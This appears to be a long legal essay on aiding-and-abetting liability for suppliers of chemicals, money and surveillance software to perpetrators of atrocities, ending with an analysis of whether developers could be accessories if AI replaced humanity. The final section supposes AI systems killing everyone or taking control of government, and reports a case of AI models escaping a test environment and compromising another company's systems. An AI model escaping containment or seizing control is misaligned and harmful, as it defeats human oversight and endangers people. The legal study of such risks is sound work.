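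Indifference is also not obviously much better than malice. If Olsen's only feeling about a thousand deaths is that they do not affect her profit margin, it matters little to the prisoners that she did not hate them.

The difficult cases for the knowledge test are mostly cases of remote or ordinary help. The farmer's vegetables give the police little or no help in torturing anyone, so a court can acquit him on that ground without considering his purpose, just as the court did with its hypothetical grocer in Mbarushimana's case. On the better reading of Rasche's acquittal, the American judges did the same, although they probably drew the line in the wrong place. The knowledge test is therefore preferable if courts require real knowledge and take the substantial contribution requirement seriously, although the purpose test would be easier to defend if they did neither.

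### A seller who knows and regrets

Suppose Olsen has sold the commander twenty tins a month for a year. In March he tells her that he and his officers use five a month to gas prisoners and the rest to kill lice. She is horrified, but she has a loan to repay, so she sends the April order at the usual price.

Under the knowledge test, she is guilty from April if her gas contributes substantially to the killing. Her regret might shorten her sentence, as Steinbrinck's disapproval probably did. The French court would call the loan repayment her motive. Article 25(3)(d) would also cover her, because the commander and his officers are a group and she knows what they intend.

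The seller is probably not guilty in April under the purpose test as the Talisman judges applied it. She wants to sell twenty tins, and would be relieved to learn that the commander had used them all on lice. The Bemba ruling leaves her position uncertain, for the reasons already given.

Another year of identical orders makes it harder for a supplier to deny that she knows about the killing, but it does not necessarily show purpose. Her attitude to the twelfth sale may be exactly the same as her attitude to the first. To infer purpose, a court needs some sign that she has begun to want the killing to continue, or has at least arranged her business around it.

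American criminal courts have had to look for signs of purpose in cases about ordinary merchants. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), a drug company had sold morphine by mail for years to a country doctor who was supplying addicts. By the end he was buying thousands of tablets a month, far more than a legitimate practice could use. The company had offered discounts for large orders and had kept selling to him after the federal narcotics bureau warned it. The Supreme Court held that the jury could infer that the company had joined in the doctor's crime. It distinguished earlier cases about people who had sold sugar to illegal distillers, because sugar is an ordinary commodity and morphine was a restricted drug.

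In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a case about a telephone answering service with prostitutes among its customers, a California court said that a supplier's intent to further a crime may be inferred if he charges inflated prices because of it, if his product has no lawful use, or if the criminal trade is out of proportion to his legitimate business. None of these applied to Lauria, so the court ruled in his favour. But his customers' offences were minor, and the judges said that the seriousness of a crime could itself support the inference. On that view, knowingly supplying a mass murderer might be enough to show purpose, and the knowledge and purpose tests would often give the same result, though the Talisman judges did not go nearly that far.

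Benefiting from a crime is better evidence of purpose when the supplier has shaped its help to get that benefit. Judge Berzon thought that the allegations against Cisco would probably satisfy the purpose test too. The plaintiffs alleged that the company had tailored its software and training to the persecution of a religious group, and would not have won the contracts otherwise. In an earlier case about child slavery on cocoa farms, her court had inferred purpose from the claim that chocolate companies supported the practice to keep their costs down. Talisman also benefited from the crimes near its oil fields, but the plaintiffs could not show that it had built the roads or airstrips to obtain that benefit.

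Olsen's later conduct could therefore lead to her conviction even under the stricter test. If the commander asks for gas without its warning agent and she produces a special batch at double the price, she is no longer just filling her usual order. The same is true if the barracks burn down, leaving no lice to kill, and she offers him a discount to keep buying. If she instead cuts the order to fifteen tins and sends an employee to make sure he uses them all on the barracks, she has good evidence that she did not want to help him kill.

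## Chemical, industrial and surveillance suppliers in recent courts

During its war with Iran in the 1980s, Iraq bought large quantities of thiodiglycol, a chemical used in textile dyeing and ballpoint ink that can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Iraq used the gas against Iranians and later against its own Kurdish population, most notoriously at Halabja in March 1988, when an attack with several chemical agents killed thousands.

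Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol between 1984 and 1988. Some of it came from Alcolac, a manufacturer in Baltimore, through a trading firm in New York. Dutch courts sent van Anraat to prison for complicity in war crimes, while an American court dismissed a lawsuit against Alcolac without hearing any evidence. The two cases are about as close to a controlled comparison as this area of law offers, because the courts applied different legal tests to sales of the same chemical to the same final customer.

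### The trader and the manufacturer

Italian police arrested van Anraat in 1989 at the request of the United States, but he fled to Baghdad and lived there until the 2003 invasion. Dutch police arrested him in 2004. He said he had thought the chemical was for the textile industry.

In May 2007 the Court of Appeal in The Hague rejected van Anraat's account and concluded that he had known the Iraqis would, in the ordinary course of events, use the gas. That finding is very close to the Rome Statute's definition of knowledge. In 1984 United Nations experts had confirmed that Iraq was using mustard gas, and the United States had restricted exports of thiodiglycol to Iraq. The paperwork for some of van Anraat's shipments hid their real destination, and an honest supplier to textile mills would have had no reason to hide it.

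The judges also found that van Anraat had acted only for profit. That finding would have helped him greatly under a purpose test, but it was no defence under the test the Dutch court applied, and the court raised his sentence from fifteen years to seventeen. The Dutch Supreme Court later took six months off because the proceedings had lasted too long.

The prosecutors had also charged van Anraat with complicity in genocide, but both the trial court and the appeal court acquitted him of that. Dutch law normally accepts conditional intent from a helper, and the prosecutors argued that it should be enough for genocide too. The courts instead followed the international tribunals and required proof that he had known that Iraq's leaders intended to destroy the Kurds as a group, at least in part. They did not find enough evidence of this. A trader who read the newspapers could have known that an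 army was using gas at the front without knowing what its leaders had planned for the Kurds in the north. Much of the evidence of that plan emerged only after Kurdish fighters captured Iraqi secret police files in 1991.

The quantity of the chemical was better evidence against van Anraat than the quantity of gas had been against Bruno Tesch. Auschwitz needed tonnes of pesticide for its barracks, but Iraq's textile mills could hardly have used thiodiglycol on this scale. Nobody could trace a particular bomb to van Anraat's deliveries, but he had supplied so much of the total that the judges were satisfied that some of his chemical was in the gas Iraq used in 1987 and 1988. The case against Gerhard Peters, the manager of Degesch, had failed at this point only because an SS officer might have kept Peters's whole supply away from the killing, and van Anraat had no such intermediary.

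Kurdish victims and their relatives sued Alcolac in Maryland under the Alien Tort Statute. The company had pleaded guilty in 1989 to an export offence involving thiodiglycol. But in *Aziz v. Alcolac* (2011), the federal appeals court for the region required the plaintiffs to show that Alcolac had sold the chemical for the purpose of facilitating the attacks. Their complaint asserted this purpose in a single sentence. The judges found no facts in the complaint to support it and dismissed the claim without having to decide what the company had known.

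If the two defendants had swapped courts, van Anraat would probably have won, because he sold to Iraq for money and nothing suggests that he cared whom Iraq gassed. It is less clear that Alcolac would have lost in The Hague. Van Anraat dealt with the Iraqis himself, but Alcolac sold to a trading firm in New York, so a Dutch court might have found that its managers did not know where the drums would end up.

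The different tests therefore explain only part of the difference in outcome, but they do explain why the American case ended so early. A manufacturer's letters and telexes can show what it knew about a customer, but they rarely show that it wanted the customer's victims to die. A plaintiff who must allege facts about the company's purpose before seeing any of its files will usually have none to allege.

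Alcolac's guilty plea suggests that suppliers are easier to hold responsible through export cases, because prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone used the chemical to hurt people. Similar reasoning helps explain the charges in the largest recent case against a company.

### Lafarge's payments in Syria

The French cement company Lafarge acquired an unfinished plant at Jalabiya, in north-eastern Syria, in 2007. Production began in 2010, a year before the uprising against Bashar al-Assad. Other French companies started leaving the country in July 2012, according to Justice Info's *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026), but Lafarge evacuated only its foreign staff and kept its Syrian employees at work. To get trucks, raw materials and workers through the area, it paid the armed groups Islamic State, the al-Nusra Front and Ahrar al-Sham.

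On 13 April 2026, the Paris Criminal Court found that these payments, made in 2013 and 2014, came to nearly 5.6 million euros. It convicted the company and four former executives of financing terrorism and violating international sanctions.

| Former executive | Position | Prison sentence | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruno Lafont | Chairman and chief executive of Lafarge | 6 years | €225,000 |
| Christian Herrault | Deputy chief operating officer, responsible for Syria | 5 years | €225,000 |
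| Bruno Pescheux | Executive of the Syrian subsidiary | 5 years | €225,000 |
| Frédéric Jolibois | Executive of the Syrian subsidiary | 3 years, 2 of them suspended | €80,000 |

The court also convicted several intermediaries and plant security officers, but only of financing terrorism. None of them attended the hearing. Their sentences ranged from eighteen months to seven years, so at least one received a longer term than the man who ran the group. Lafont and Herrault went to prison straight from the courtroom. Their lawyers said they would appeal, so the findings against them are not final.

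Lafarge itself was fined 1.125 million euros for financing terrorism, the maximum under French law but only about a fifth of what the armed groups had received. The company and the four executives must also pay 4.57 million euros between them for breaking the sanctions. In 2022, Lafarge had pleaded guilty in the United States over some of the same facts and agreed to pay about $778 million.

The defence argued that the armed groups had extorted the money. The presiding judge, Isabelle Prévost-Desprez, replied that Lafarge could have closed the plant once it learned of the demands. She also pointed out that the company had received benefits in return, including cleared roads, passes for its trucks and protection from Turkish competitors. Extortion victims do not normally negotiate for protection from competitors. The defence also said that Lafarge had kept the plant open for the sake of its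 Syrian staff, but employees told the court that they had crossed areas with snipers and that the company had threatened to dismiss them if they stayed away.

The judge added that nobody could have been unaware of Islamic State's atrocities, and gave the genocide of the Yazidis as an example. That genocide began in August 2014, so it cannot show what the executives knew when they approved the payments in 2013. This hardly matters for the charge of financing terrorism, since the United Nations already listed Islamic State and al-Nusra as terrorist organisations in 2013. It could matter a good deal in the other investigation of Lafarge, for complicity in crimes against humanity.

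### Why the money was easier to punish

Under Article 421-2-2 of the French penal code, a person finances terrorism by providing money intending or knowing that somebody will use at least part of it for terrorist acts. This is an offence even if no attack takes place. A prosecutor has to prove the payment and what the payer knew about the recipient, but does not have to identify a victim or show that the money made any killing easier.

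To prove complicity in crimes against humanity, the prosecution must show that the armed groups committed such crimes, that Lafarge's help made it easier to prepare or commit them, and that the accused knew about the crimes when they paid. Suppose Olsen, the hypothetical wholesaler, sends the commander money to buy gas for killing his prisoners, and a clerk steals it on the way. She has not helped to kill anyone, but if the commander counted as a terrorist, she could still be guilty of financing him. A law like the one on financing terrorism would have made Peters much easier to convict.

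IFHV, an institute for international humanitarian law in Bochum, warns against reading the verdict as a change in international criminal law. It attributes the conviction to the structure of French law, especially the article's requirement of mere knowledge. The warning is sensible for prosecutors at the International Criminal Court, who may have to prove purpose. In France, the mental state is probably not the main obstacle, because the country's highest criminal court had already accepted knowledge as sufficient for complicity in 2021. It is harder to connect money that a company paid at checkpoints to specific crimes against civilians.

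The April judgment may help with that task because it found that the money had allowed the groups to arm themselves, expand and train fighters who committed atrocities. But the verdict did not depend on that effect, and a court trying the complicity charge would have to examine the matter itself. Kiefer, who works for Sherpa, one of the two organisations that brought the case, confirms in *An unprecedented verdict* that the company is still under investigation for complicity. She describes the charge as going beyond financing to participation in the gravest violations of international law.

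The choice of charge also affected the victims. About 190 former Syrian employees asked to join the trial as civil parties, but the court refused because financing terrorism harms the public interest rather than particular individuals. The court therefore convicted on the easier charge without recognising the people who had worked under sniper fire. To convict Lafarge of complicity, a court would have to establish what happened to the victims of the armed groups and how the company contributed to it.

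### An oil field in Sudan

Swedish prosecutors accuse Ian Lundin and Alex Schneiter, former executives of Lundin Oil, of complicity in grave war crimes in what is now South Sudan. Lundin was chief executive of his family's firm from 1998 to 2002, and Schneiter was its vice president.

The company struck oil in 1999 in a concession called Block 5A. According to Justice Info's *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs accused in Sudan*, prosecutors say the two men asked the Sudanese government to make its army responsible for security there. The army and an allied militia then fought to take control of the area. Prosecutors say these forces bombed the area from transport planes, shot civilians from helicopters, abducted people, plundered villages and burned crops. The alleged crimes continued until 2003.

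The alleged help is the request itself, not goods or money, so it is closer to encouragement than to supply. When prosecutors announced the charges in 2021, they said that the men had made their demands either understanding that the army and militia were waging war unlawfully or at least indifferent to whether they were. Swedish law treats such indifference as a form of intent, similar to conditional intent in German law, so prosecutors do not have to prove that either man wanted villages burned.

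A request for security can be innocent. A company that asks the police to guard its gate has not asked them to beat trespassers, even if an officer does. The prosecution argues that the government did not control Block 5A, so asking the army to secure it meant asking for an offensive. That inference is reasonable if the men knew the military situation, but it proves only that they expected fighting, which can be lawful. The prosecutors also need to show that the men knew this army would attack civilians or did not care whether it would. Requests made after the first villages had burned would be much better evidence of this than one made in 1999.

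Talisman, the Canadian oil company, won its case in New York over the same war because the plaintiffs could not prove purpose. Lundin and Schneiter might also win under that rule, since they could have wanted their oil field secured without wanting the army to bomb the people who lived there. But asking an army to act is stronger evidence of purpose than building a road that the army happens to use.

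Both men deny the charges and dispute the prosecution's account of the company's relationship with the government. In March 2026, prosecutors asked for ten years in prison for Lundin and six for Schneiter. TRT World's *Two oil executives go on trial in Sweden for 'war crimes'*, a report from the start of the trial, says they also wanted to ban both men from business for ten years and confiscate 1.4 billion kronor, about $127 million, from the company. That sum was supposed to match what the company had gained from the crimes, so it is far closer to a real deterrent than Lafarge's fine in Paris.

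The trial, the longest in Swedish history, opened in September 2023 after an investigation that produced an 80,000-page report. Hearings ended in May 2026. The court had planned to give judgment on 3 December but postponed it to 17 February 2027 because it needed more time to write the decision (Stockholms tingsrätt, *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan*, 2026).

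### What Cisco was alleged to have built

Cases against software suppliers raise the same questions about knowledge and contribution, but a supplier can tailor software to a customer far more precisely than a chemical. The most detailed allegations concern Cisco, the American maker of networking equipment, and the Chinese government's persecution of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement it outlawed in 1999.

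Justice Sonia Sotomayor summarised the allegations in her dissent in the US Supreme Court case *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026). The Chinese Communist Party wanted a national surveillance system, the Golden Shield, that could find Falun Gong members through their online activity and collect their addresses, browsing histories, finances and family connections. Chinese engineers did not yet know how to build this, so the Party invited American companies to submit proposals. Cisco won the right to design the system in 2001 and later received contracts to develop it.

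The plaintiffs said that Cisco's engineers in the United States had analysed how Falun Gong members used the internet and built those patterns into the system so that it could identify individual users. They said the system monitored Falun Gong traffic in real time and shared the results with the Party, and that engineers in San Jose kept maintaining and expanding it. They also said Cisco later added video surveillance that worked with facial recognition, which the police could use to identify people at protests or religious gatherings.

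The complaint also alleged that Cisco's brochures at Chinese trade shows promoted its technology as useful for *douzheng*, the Party's word for its campaigns of violent struggle. In internal files, the company allegedly called Falun Gong an "evil cult" and promised to meet the programme's repressive aims. The plaintiffs alleged that interrogators then used information from the Golden Shield, including details about their relatives, to force them to give up their beliefs.

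No court has tested the allegations against Cisco. Sotomayor had to assume they were true because Cisco was asking the courts to dismiss the case before trial. Cisco has denied customising its products for repression and says it sells the same equipment around the world. Ludwig Topf similarly claimed that his firm had supplied only standard ovens, but the firm's own drawings contradicted him. Cisco's design documents could show whether it customised its products.

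If the allegations are true, the evidence of knowledge is better than in most of the older cases. An engineer who writes a program to recognise Falun Gong members must know whom it is meant to find, whereas an ordinary router carries anyone's email and a general search tool can be used to look for fraud. The engineer may still not know what happens to the members afterwards, but the brochures and internal files could show that at least the people who read them did.

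It is also easier to show that a supplier knew about abuses when it acted if it maintained the system than if it only sold it. If a company delivers a system in 2001 and learns about the torture in 2005, it may have a defense for the original sale, but a much weaker one for upgrades it makes in 2006.

### The Supreme Court's decision

The Cisco plaintiffs sued in 2011, and the federal appeals court in California allowed their case to go ahead in 2023 under the knowledge test. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 on 23 June 2026. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion held that courts may not create new rights to sue for violations of international law under the Alien Tort Statute. This rules out suits under the statute against torturers, and therefore against those who help them.

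In 2004 the Court had left judges a narrow power to recognise such claims if they were firmly based in international law and prudent to allow. Barrett's reasons for abolishing it were that the Constitution leaves the creation of new rights to sue to Congress, and that these cases almost always require an American court to judge the conduct of a foreign government. She left alone the three offences that lawyers had in mind when Congress passed the statute in 1789 (piracy, violating safe conducts and infringing the rights of ambassadors), but these are unlikely to help a victim of a surveillance company.

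One plaintiff, an American citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act, which makes a person liable if he "subjects" someone to torture. The Court held that the Act does not cover people who merely help others commit torture. Eight of the nine justices agreed with the result.

Sotomayor disagreed on both points, though Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined her only on the first. She accused the majority of overruling the 2004 decision without admitting it, and asked why judges could recognise claims for three old offences but not for genocide. The majority answered that judges in 1789 thought they were discovering those three in existing law, and saw no need to revisit them. This explains why the exception exists but does little to justify limiting it to those three offences.

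She also thought the fear of diplomatic trouble was exaggerated in this case. Congress and successive administrations had condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong for years, and China had not objected to the lawsuit. In her view, courts could reject the occasional dangerous claim without barring every claim. By 2022, plaintiffs had filed only about 300 suits under the statute, and 52 had succeeded.

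In interpreting the Torture Victim Protection Act, Sotomayor argued that it would be natural to say that a company that equips a torture chamber with all the necessary tools has subjected the victims to torture. Barrett thought the word "subjected" required a causal connection between the torturer and the victim, whereas a helper may be one or more steps removed. Barrett's reading fits the ordinary meaning of the word better, even if the result is unattractive, because most people would say that the guard who used the tools subjected the prisoner to torture and that the company helped him.

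The majority did not discuss whether a helper needs knowledge or purpose, though the decision can be mistaken for a ruling in favour of the purpose test because a company accused of knowing help won. Nor did the majority say that Cisco's alleged conduct was lawful, and Cisco did not dispute before the Court that international law recognises aiding and abetting. The appeals court's judgment in favour of the knowledge test no longer stands, but its survey of international law is as accurate as it was before. The disagreement among American appeals courts is now mostly of historical interest, since they can no longer hear the kind of claim that divided them.

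The Court also did not rule on criminal cases. Federal prosecutors can still charge people with helping in torture, genocide or war crimes where the relevant statutes apply, and other countries can use their own laws. The practical loss is still large, because victims could bring a lawsuit without anyone's permission but cannot make an American prosecutor bring a case against a major American company.

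### The French surveillance companies

Victims have more power in France, where they can join a criminal case as civil parties and, together with human rights organisations, ask an investigating judge to open one even if the prosecutor is unwilling. The case against Amesys, a French company that sold surveillance technology to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya, began that way.

Amesys signed its contract in 2007. Its technology intercepted communications and processed the data. According to TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives*, two human rights organisations filed a complaint in October 2011, alleging that the Libyan security services used the technology to find and torture opponents. In March 2012 prosecutors concluded that there were insufficient grounds for an investigation, but a judge opened one that May, and an appeal court allowed it to continue. Six Libyan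 victims eventually joined the case.

In 2016 investigators obtained dozens of documents from Gaddafi's security services that reportedly showed how extensively the services had used the technology to track, arrest and torture opponents. Such files give surveillance cases an advantage over cases about chemicals, because a gas chamber leaves no record of which supplier each tin came from, while an intelligence file may contain both an intercepted email and the name of the person police arrested because of it.

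In June and July 2021, the investigating judges charged Amesys, two executives and two other employees with complicity in torture. At this stage of a French case, a charge means that the judges have serious evidence against a suspect, but a trial may not follow. In November 2022, the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the charges against the company and the two executives but cancelled those against the two other employees. The judges later appointed a technical expert, and as of April 2025 the case was still under investigation, more than thirteen years after the Ligue des droits de l'Homme and the human rights federation FIDH filed the complaint. Patrick Baudouin, the Ligue's president, said he hoped the case would lead to France's first trial of a company for complicity in torture.

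A parallel case concerned sales to Egypt under Abdel Fattah al-Sisi by Nexa Technologies, which had taken over Amesys's surveillance business. In 2021, judges charged Nexa's president, former president and director general with complicity in torture and forced disappearances, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *French executives of Amesys and Nexa Technologies face torture charges*. The charges against the company and four executives and employees were later dismissed (TRIAL International, 2023).

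The third company, Qosmos, made software components. In July 2012 the same two organisations accused it of supplying surveillance equipment to Assad's government in Syria. Qosmos denied ever having had a contract with the Syrian government. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Qosmos lawsuit (re Syria)*, a judge dismissed the case on 31 December 2020 because there was too little evidence of a causal link between the equipment, described as defective, and torture or crimes against humanity.

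A component maker can easily benefit from this requirement. If a surveillance system never works properly, or the police catch people by other means, its supplier has not contributed to torture, even if he hoped to. But the requirement does not protect a component maker whose part works. Software that sorts intercepted messages may be a small part of the system but still lead the police to the victim.

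### Whether prosecutors charged the engineers

Prosecutors and plaintiffs in these cases have concentrated on companies and the people who ran them. The Cisco plaintiffs sued two executives but none of the engineers who allegedly wrote the programs. In the French cases, the only people named in 2021 were three senior managers from Nexa and Philippe Vannier, who headed Amesys until 2010.

The two Amesys employees come closest to an exception. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France* (2022) reports the complainants' account of the appeal ruling, which distinguishes them from the executives but does not describe their work, so it is unclear whether either was an engineer. Neither now faces charges, and no engineer has stood trial over any of these surveillance systems.

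That record does not exempt engineers from prosecution. A prosecutor with limited time will naturally start with the person who signed the contract, because he could have refused it and usually left letters about it. An engineer's contribution may also be hard to separate from that of his colleagues. But neither fact is a defence in itself. The Soviet authorities imprisoned Topf's engineers, and a German court convicted a camp secretary.

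An engineer's legal exposure depends on what he saw and what he did next. Suppose a surveillance company employs two programmers. The first writes a fast way to search stored messages and never learns who will buy it. The second spends three months in the customer's monitoring centre, where officers ask him to rank a list of dissidents by how often they telephone one another. He hears that two people at the top of the list have died in custody, and he continues to improve the ranking. A court applying the knowledge test would have little trouble distinguishing the two, even if they had the same job title and salary.

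## Whether replacing humanity with AI would be a crime that someone could aid

The surveillance programmer who kept improving the list of dissidents was helping police officers who tortured people, and torture was already a crime. Someone who works on a project to replace humanity may not be helping anyone commit a crime. No country appears to make replacing humanity a crime, so a prosecutor would have to show that the events amounted to some existing crime and then find a person who had committed it.

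Whether replacing humanity with AI would be a crime that someone could aid depends on how the replacement happens. Suppose Marsh runs an AI laboratory and is deciding whether to release a new system. He might use it as a weapon to kill everyone. He might expect it to kill everyone but release it for another reason, such as money or a belief that machines deserve to replace humans. He might think there is a one in ten chance that it will kill everyone, and release it anyway. Or the system might kill nobody, but people might slowly lose control of their governments or stop having children.

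| What happens | Murder or manslaughter | Extermination | Genocide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh uses the system to kill everyone | Murder | Yes, if a state or organisation had a policy of attack | Probably not |
| He releases it expecting it to kill | Murder | Doubtful | Probably not |
| He releases it knowing of a risk, and it kills | Manslaughter, or murder in some countries | Almost certainly not | No |
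| Humanity dwindles or loses control without killing | Neither | No | Only if someone prevents births in a protected group |

### Killing on purpose

Murder is the simplest charge if Marsh wants everyone dead. It requires no policy and no particular kind of victim, and someone who kills through a machine is still a murderer. In an English case of 1840, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the child's nurse a bottle of laudanum and called it medicine. The nurse never used it, but the nurse's five-year-old son gave some to the baby, and the court held the mother guilty of murder. Like that boy, an AI system cannot commit a crime, so Marsh would be the principal, and an engineer who knew the plan and helped with it would be an accessory.

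Under the Rome Statute, extermination also requires that the attack on civilians carry out a state's or an organisation's policy. If Marsh stole a copy of the system and acted alone, his attack would not meet this requirement, however many people died. If his laboratory adopted the plan, it might count as an organisation. Judges of the International Criminal Court disagreed about what counts as an organisation in 2010, when they authorised an investigation of the violence after Kenya's 2007 election. The majority asked whether a group was capable of acts that infringe basic human values, while Judge Hans-Peter Kaul thought that it had to resemble a state. A laboratory able to kill everyone would easily pass the majority's test but could fail Kaul's.

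Killing all of humanity might not count as genocide, because the Genocide Convention protects only national, ethnic, racial and religious groups. A prosecutor could answer that someone who means to kill everyone also means to kill every Dane and every Sikh. But the Convention requires an intent to destroy the group "as such". Appeal judges at the Rwanda tribunal read those words to mean that the killer must choose victims at least partly because they belong to the group, and Marsh would kill the Danes only because they are human. Strangely, he would be guilty of genocide if he killed the Danes for being Danish and spared everyone else. Whether the charge was genocide or murder would make little practical difference, because murder already carries the heaviest sentences.

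### Expecting the system to kill

If Marsh does not care whether anyone dies but is sure that his system will kill, an English jury can still convict him of murder. Since *R v Woollin* (1998), a jury may find that a person intended a death if it was virtually certain to follow from his act and he knew this. The usual example is a man who blows up an airliner to collect the insurance on its cargo.

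Marsh's position changes if he thinks the deaths are only probable. In England, his crime would normally drop to manslaughter. A German court could still convict him of an intentional killing if he accepted the deaths, because conditional intent is enough there. Many American states would also treat the killings as murder if his recklessness showed extreme indifference to human life. A director who puts the chance of catastrophe at 60 percent could therefore be guilty of murder in one country and of a lesser crime in another.

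Extermination is a poor fit for deaths that were merely expected, because the ICTY held that civilians must be the primary object of the attack. If Marsh wants machines to replace humanity, people are plainly the object. If he only wants to win a market, his lawyers could argue that he attacked no one and that the laboratory's policy was to sell a product. The argument is ugly because he knew what would happen, but it has some support in the text, and he would need it only against the international charge.

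### Taking a known risk

Most people building advanced AI say they want it to go well, so they are more likely to knowingly take a risk than to plan to kill. Some describe the risk in public. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning the models of the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Such statements can help prove that a laboratory's staff knew of a danger, but they do not prove recklessness by themselves, since Hubinger was talking about AI in general and his job is to reduce the danger.

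To decide whether Marsh was reckless, a court has to weigh the risk against his reason for taking it. With eight billion lives at stake, even a one in ten thousand chance of killing everyone is equivalent, on average, to 800,000 deaths. Marsh might argue that his system will cure diseases, or that a less careful rival would otherwise release something worse.

The argument about the rival is stronger here than it was for Topf and Sons, because recklessness depends partly on whether the risk was justified. If Marsh's release made a catastrophe less likely, he had a good reason for it. A court should ask for evidence of that, because every laboratory in a race can claim that hurrying makes the world safer, and the claim cannot be true of all of them.

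English law also recognises manslaughter by gross negligence, which does not require the accused to have noticed the risk. However, the risk of death must have been serious and obvious from what the accused knew at the time. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist had failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes properly and so missed signs of the condition that killed him. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction because judges could not take into account what she would have learned from a proper examination. This precedent is worrying for AI because a laboratory that skips its safety tests might know too little for the risk to be obvious. A prosecutor could reply that releasing such a powerful system untested is itself obviously dangerous.

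### When there is no principal

Marsh is a human being who made a decision, but the system might instead escape during a test, before anybody has decided to release it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes a small-scale version of this. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a controlled test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. If a person had done this, a prosecutor could have charged him with hacking and charged anyone who knowingly helped him as an accessory. An AI system cannot be a criminal, so unless some human meant it to break in, there was no principal for an accessory to help.

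Huq explains in *When Autonomous AI Breaks the Law* that nobody in England can prosecute an AI system because it has no legal personality. He cites the Law Commission, the official body that advises on reforming English law, which accepts that this can leave gaps. In the Commission's example, an AI system makes false statements to investors without the company's employees knowing, and the company may escape conviction if prosecutors cannot prove knowledge or recklessness.

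This gap also protects helpers, and it is wider in German law, which allows a conviction for aiding only if the principal acted intentionally. If Marsh was merely negligent, his engineers could not be his accessories under German law, even if some of them understood the danger much better than he did. In American states that follow the Model Penal Code, a person can be an accomplice to another person's reckless killing. But if no human was even reckless, no one can be an accomplice.

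Prosecutors would then have to charge each person with his own crime. They would have to ask what duty he had, what risk he knew about or ignored, and whether his carelessness caused the deaths. He might be guilty even though the system acted by itself. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), the House of Lords held that a man who handed a drug user a loaded syringe was not guilty of manslaughter, because the user had freely chosen to inject himself. A machine's action probably does not break the chain of causation this way, since the law treats the machine as a thing.

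Giving AI systems legal personality could help their makers, because a careless developer could argue that the system had made its own free choice. It would also allow the system to be treated as the principal offender, so that people could be charged as accessories. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed in 2010 that AI systems could themselves be criminally liable. He also described two ways to hold humans liable. One treats the system as a tool for the programmer's crime, and the other holds the programmer responsible for an offence that was a natural and probable consequence of his work. The second would cover some negligent developers, but negligence should not be enough to convict them of murder.

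Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor, whose work Huq discusses, want to move the debate from blame to deterrence. Their example is an AI trading system that manipulates a market although its designers tried to prevent this. They argue that penalties could deter such a system if it counts them as costs, even though blaming it would make no sense. This might work for a trading system that expects somebody to collect the fine, but a system able to replace humanity would have no reason to expect that.

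The Law Commission does not regard every gap as a reason for new law. It gives the example of a robot that injures a child although its makers took all reasonable precautions and may not have been negligent. That is fair for an occasional accident, but a legislature could reasonably decide that no precautions are good enough for a system that might kill everyone, and forbid people to build it.

### Losing control without killing

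Murder and manslaughter require a death, and a court could not name an unconceived child as a victim. If people prefer the company of machines and have fewer and fewer children, humanity could therefore die out over several centuries without any crime causing it.

Force would change this, since preventing births in order to destroy a protected group is genocide. The Rome Statute also makes enforced sterilisation a crime against humanity, so if a government or company secretly used an AI system to sterilise a population, prosecutors could charge the people responsible even if nobody had died. Unlike sterilisation, cutting off a population's food in order to destroy it would kill people, and a system used to do this would be a means of extermination.

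Loss of control is even harder to prosecute. Laws on treason and rebellion protect particular states from particular kinds of attack, but a parliament might lawfully transfer its decisions to AI systems, one department at a time. An engineer who made those systems would not have aided a crime, even though they had helped to end human government.

### Charges that do not wait for the harm

Nobody would be left to bring or try a murder charge after human extinction, so prosecutors would have to act before a project that would kill everyone succeeded. English law has several offences that do not require a completed crime.

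| Offence | What the person does | What he must have in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted murder, Criminal Attempts Act 1981 | Goes beyond mere preparation | Intent to kill |
| Conspiracy to murder, Criminal Law Act 1977 | Agrees with someone else on a plan that involves murder | Intent to carry out the plan and to kill |
| Serious Crime Act 2007, section 44 | Does something capable of encouraging or assisting an offence | Intent to encourage or assist it |
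| Section 45 | The same | Belief that the offence will happen and that his act will encourage or assist it |
| Section 46 | Does something capable of encouraging or assisting one or more of several offences | Belief that at least one will happen, without needing to know which, and that his act will encourage or assist it |

A person can go a long way towards committing a crime before English law counts it as an attempt. In *R v Campbell* (1991), the police arrested a man who was carrying an imitation gun and a threatening note just outside a post office. The Court of Appeal held that he had not yet attempted robbery because he had not gone in. If Marsh spends a year training a system to kill everyone, he may still be only preparing, and the attempt might begin when he releases it. However, it would be no defence that his system was too weak to work, because English law punishes attempts to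 do the impossible.

Conspiracy applies much earlier. Marsh and a colleague commit it as soon as they agree to kill everyone, even if they have not written any code. But conspiracy requires at least two people, and they must agree to kill, so two executives who agree to accept a one in ten risk have not conspired to murder.

The Serious Crime Act matters most to suppliers and engineers. Section 44 resembles the purpose test, because being able to foresee that an act would help is not enough to establish intent to help. Section 45 resembles the knowledge test. Parliament enacted both, and either carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the crime is murder. The helper must also believe that the principal would act with the guilty mind the crime requires, be reckless about whether he would, or have that guilty mind himself.

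Section 45 applies whether or not anyone uses the help, so it would have removed the obstacle that led to Gerhard Peters's acquittal. If Olsen, the pesticide wholesaler, ships her tins believing that the commander will use them to gas his prisoners, she is guilty even if the police arrest him before he opens one. Prosecutors have already used section 46 against a supplier of dual-use goods. In *R v Sadique* (2013), the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a man whose business sold chemicals that drug dealers used to dilute their products.

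The Act also has a defence for someone who acted reasonably in the circumstances he knew of or reasonably believed to exist. An engineer who stayed on Marsh's project to collect evidence for the police might rely on it.

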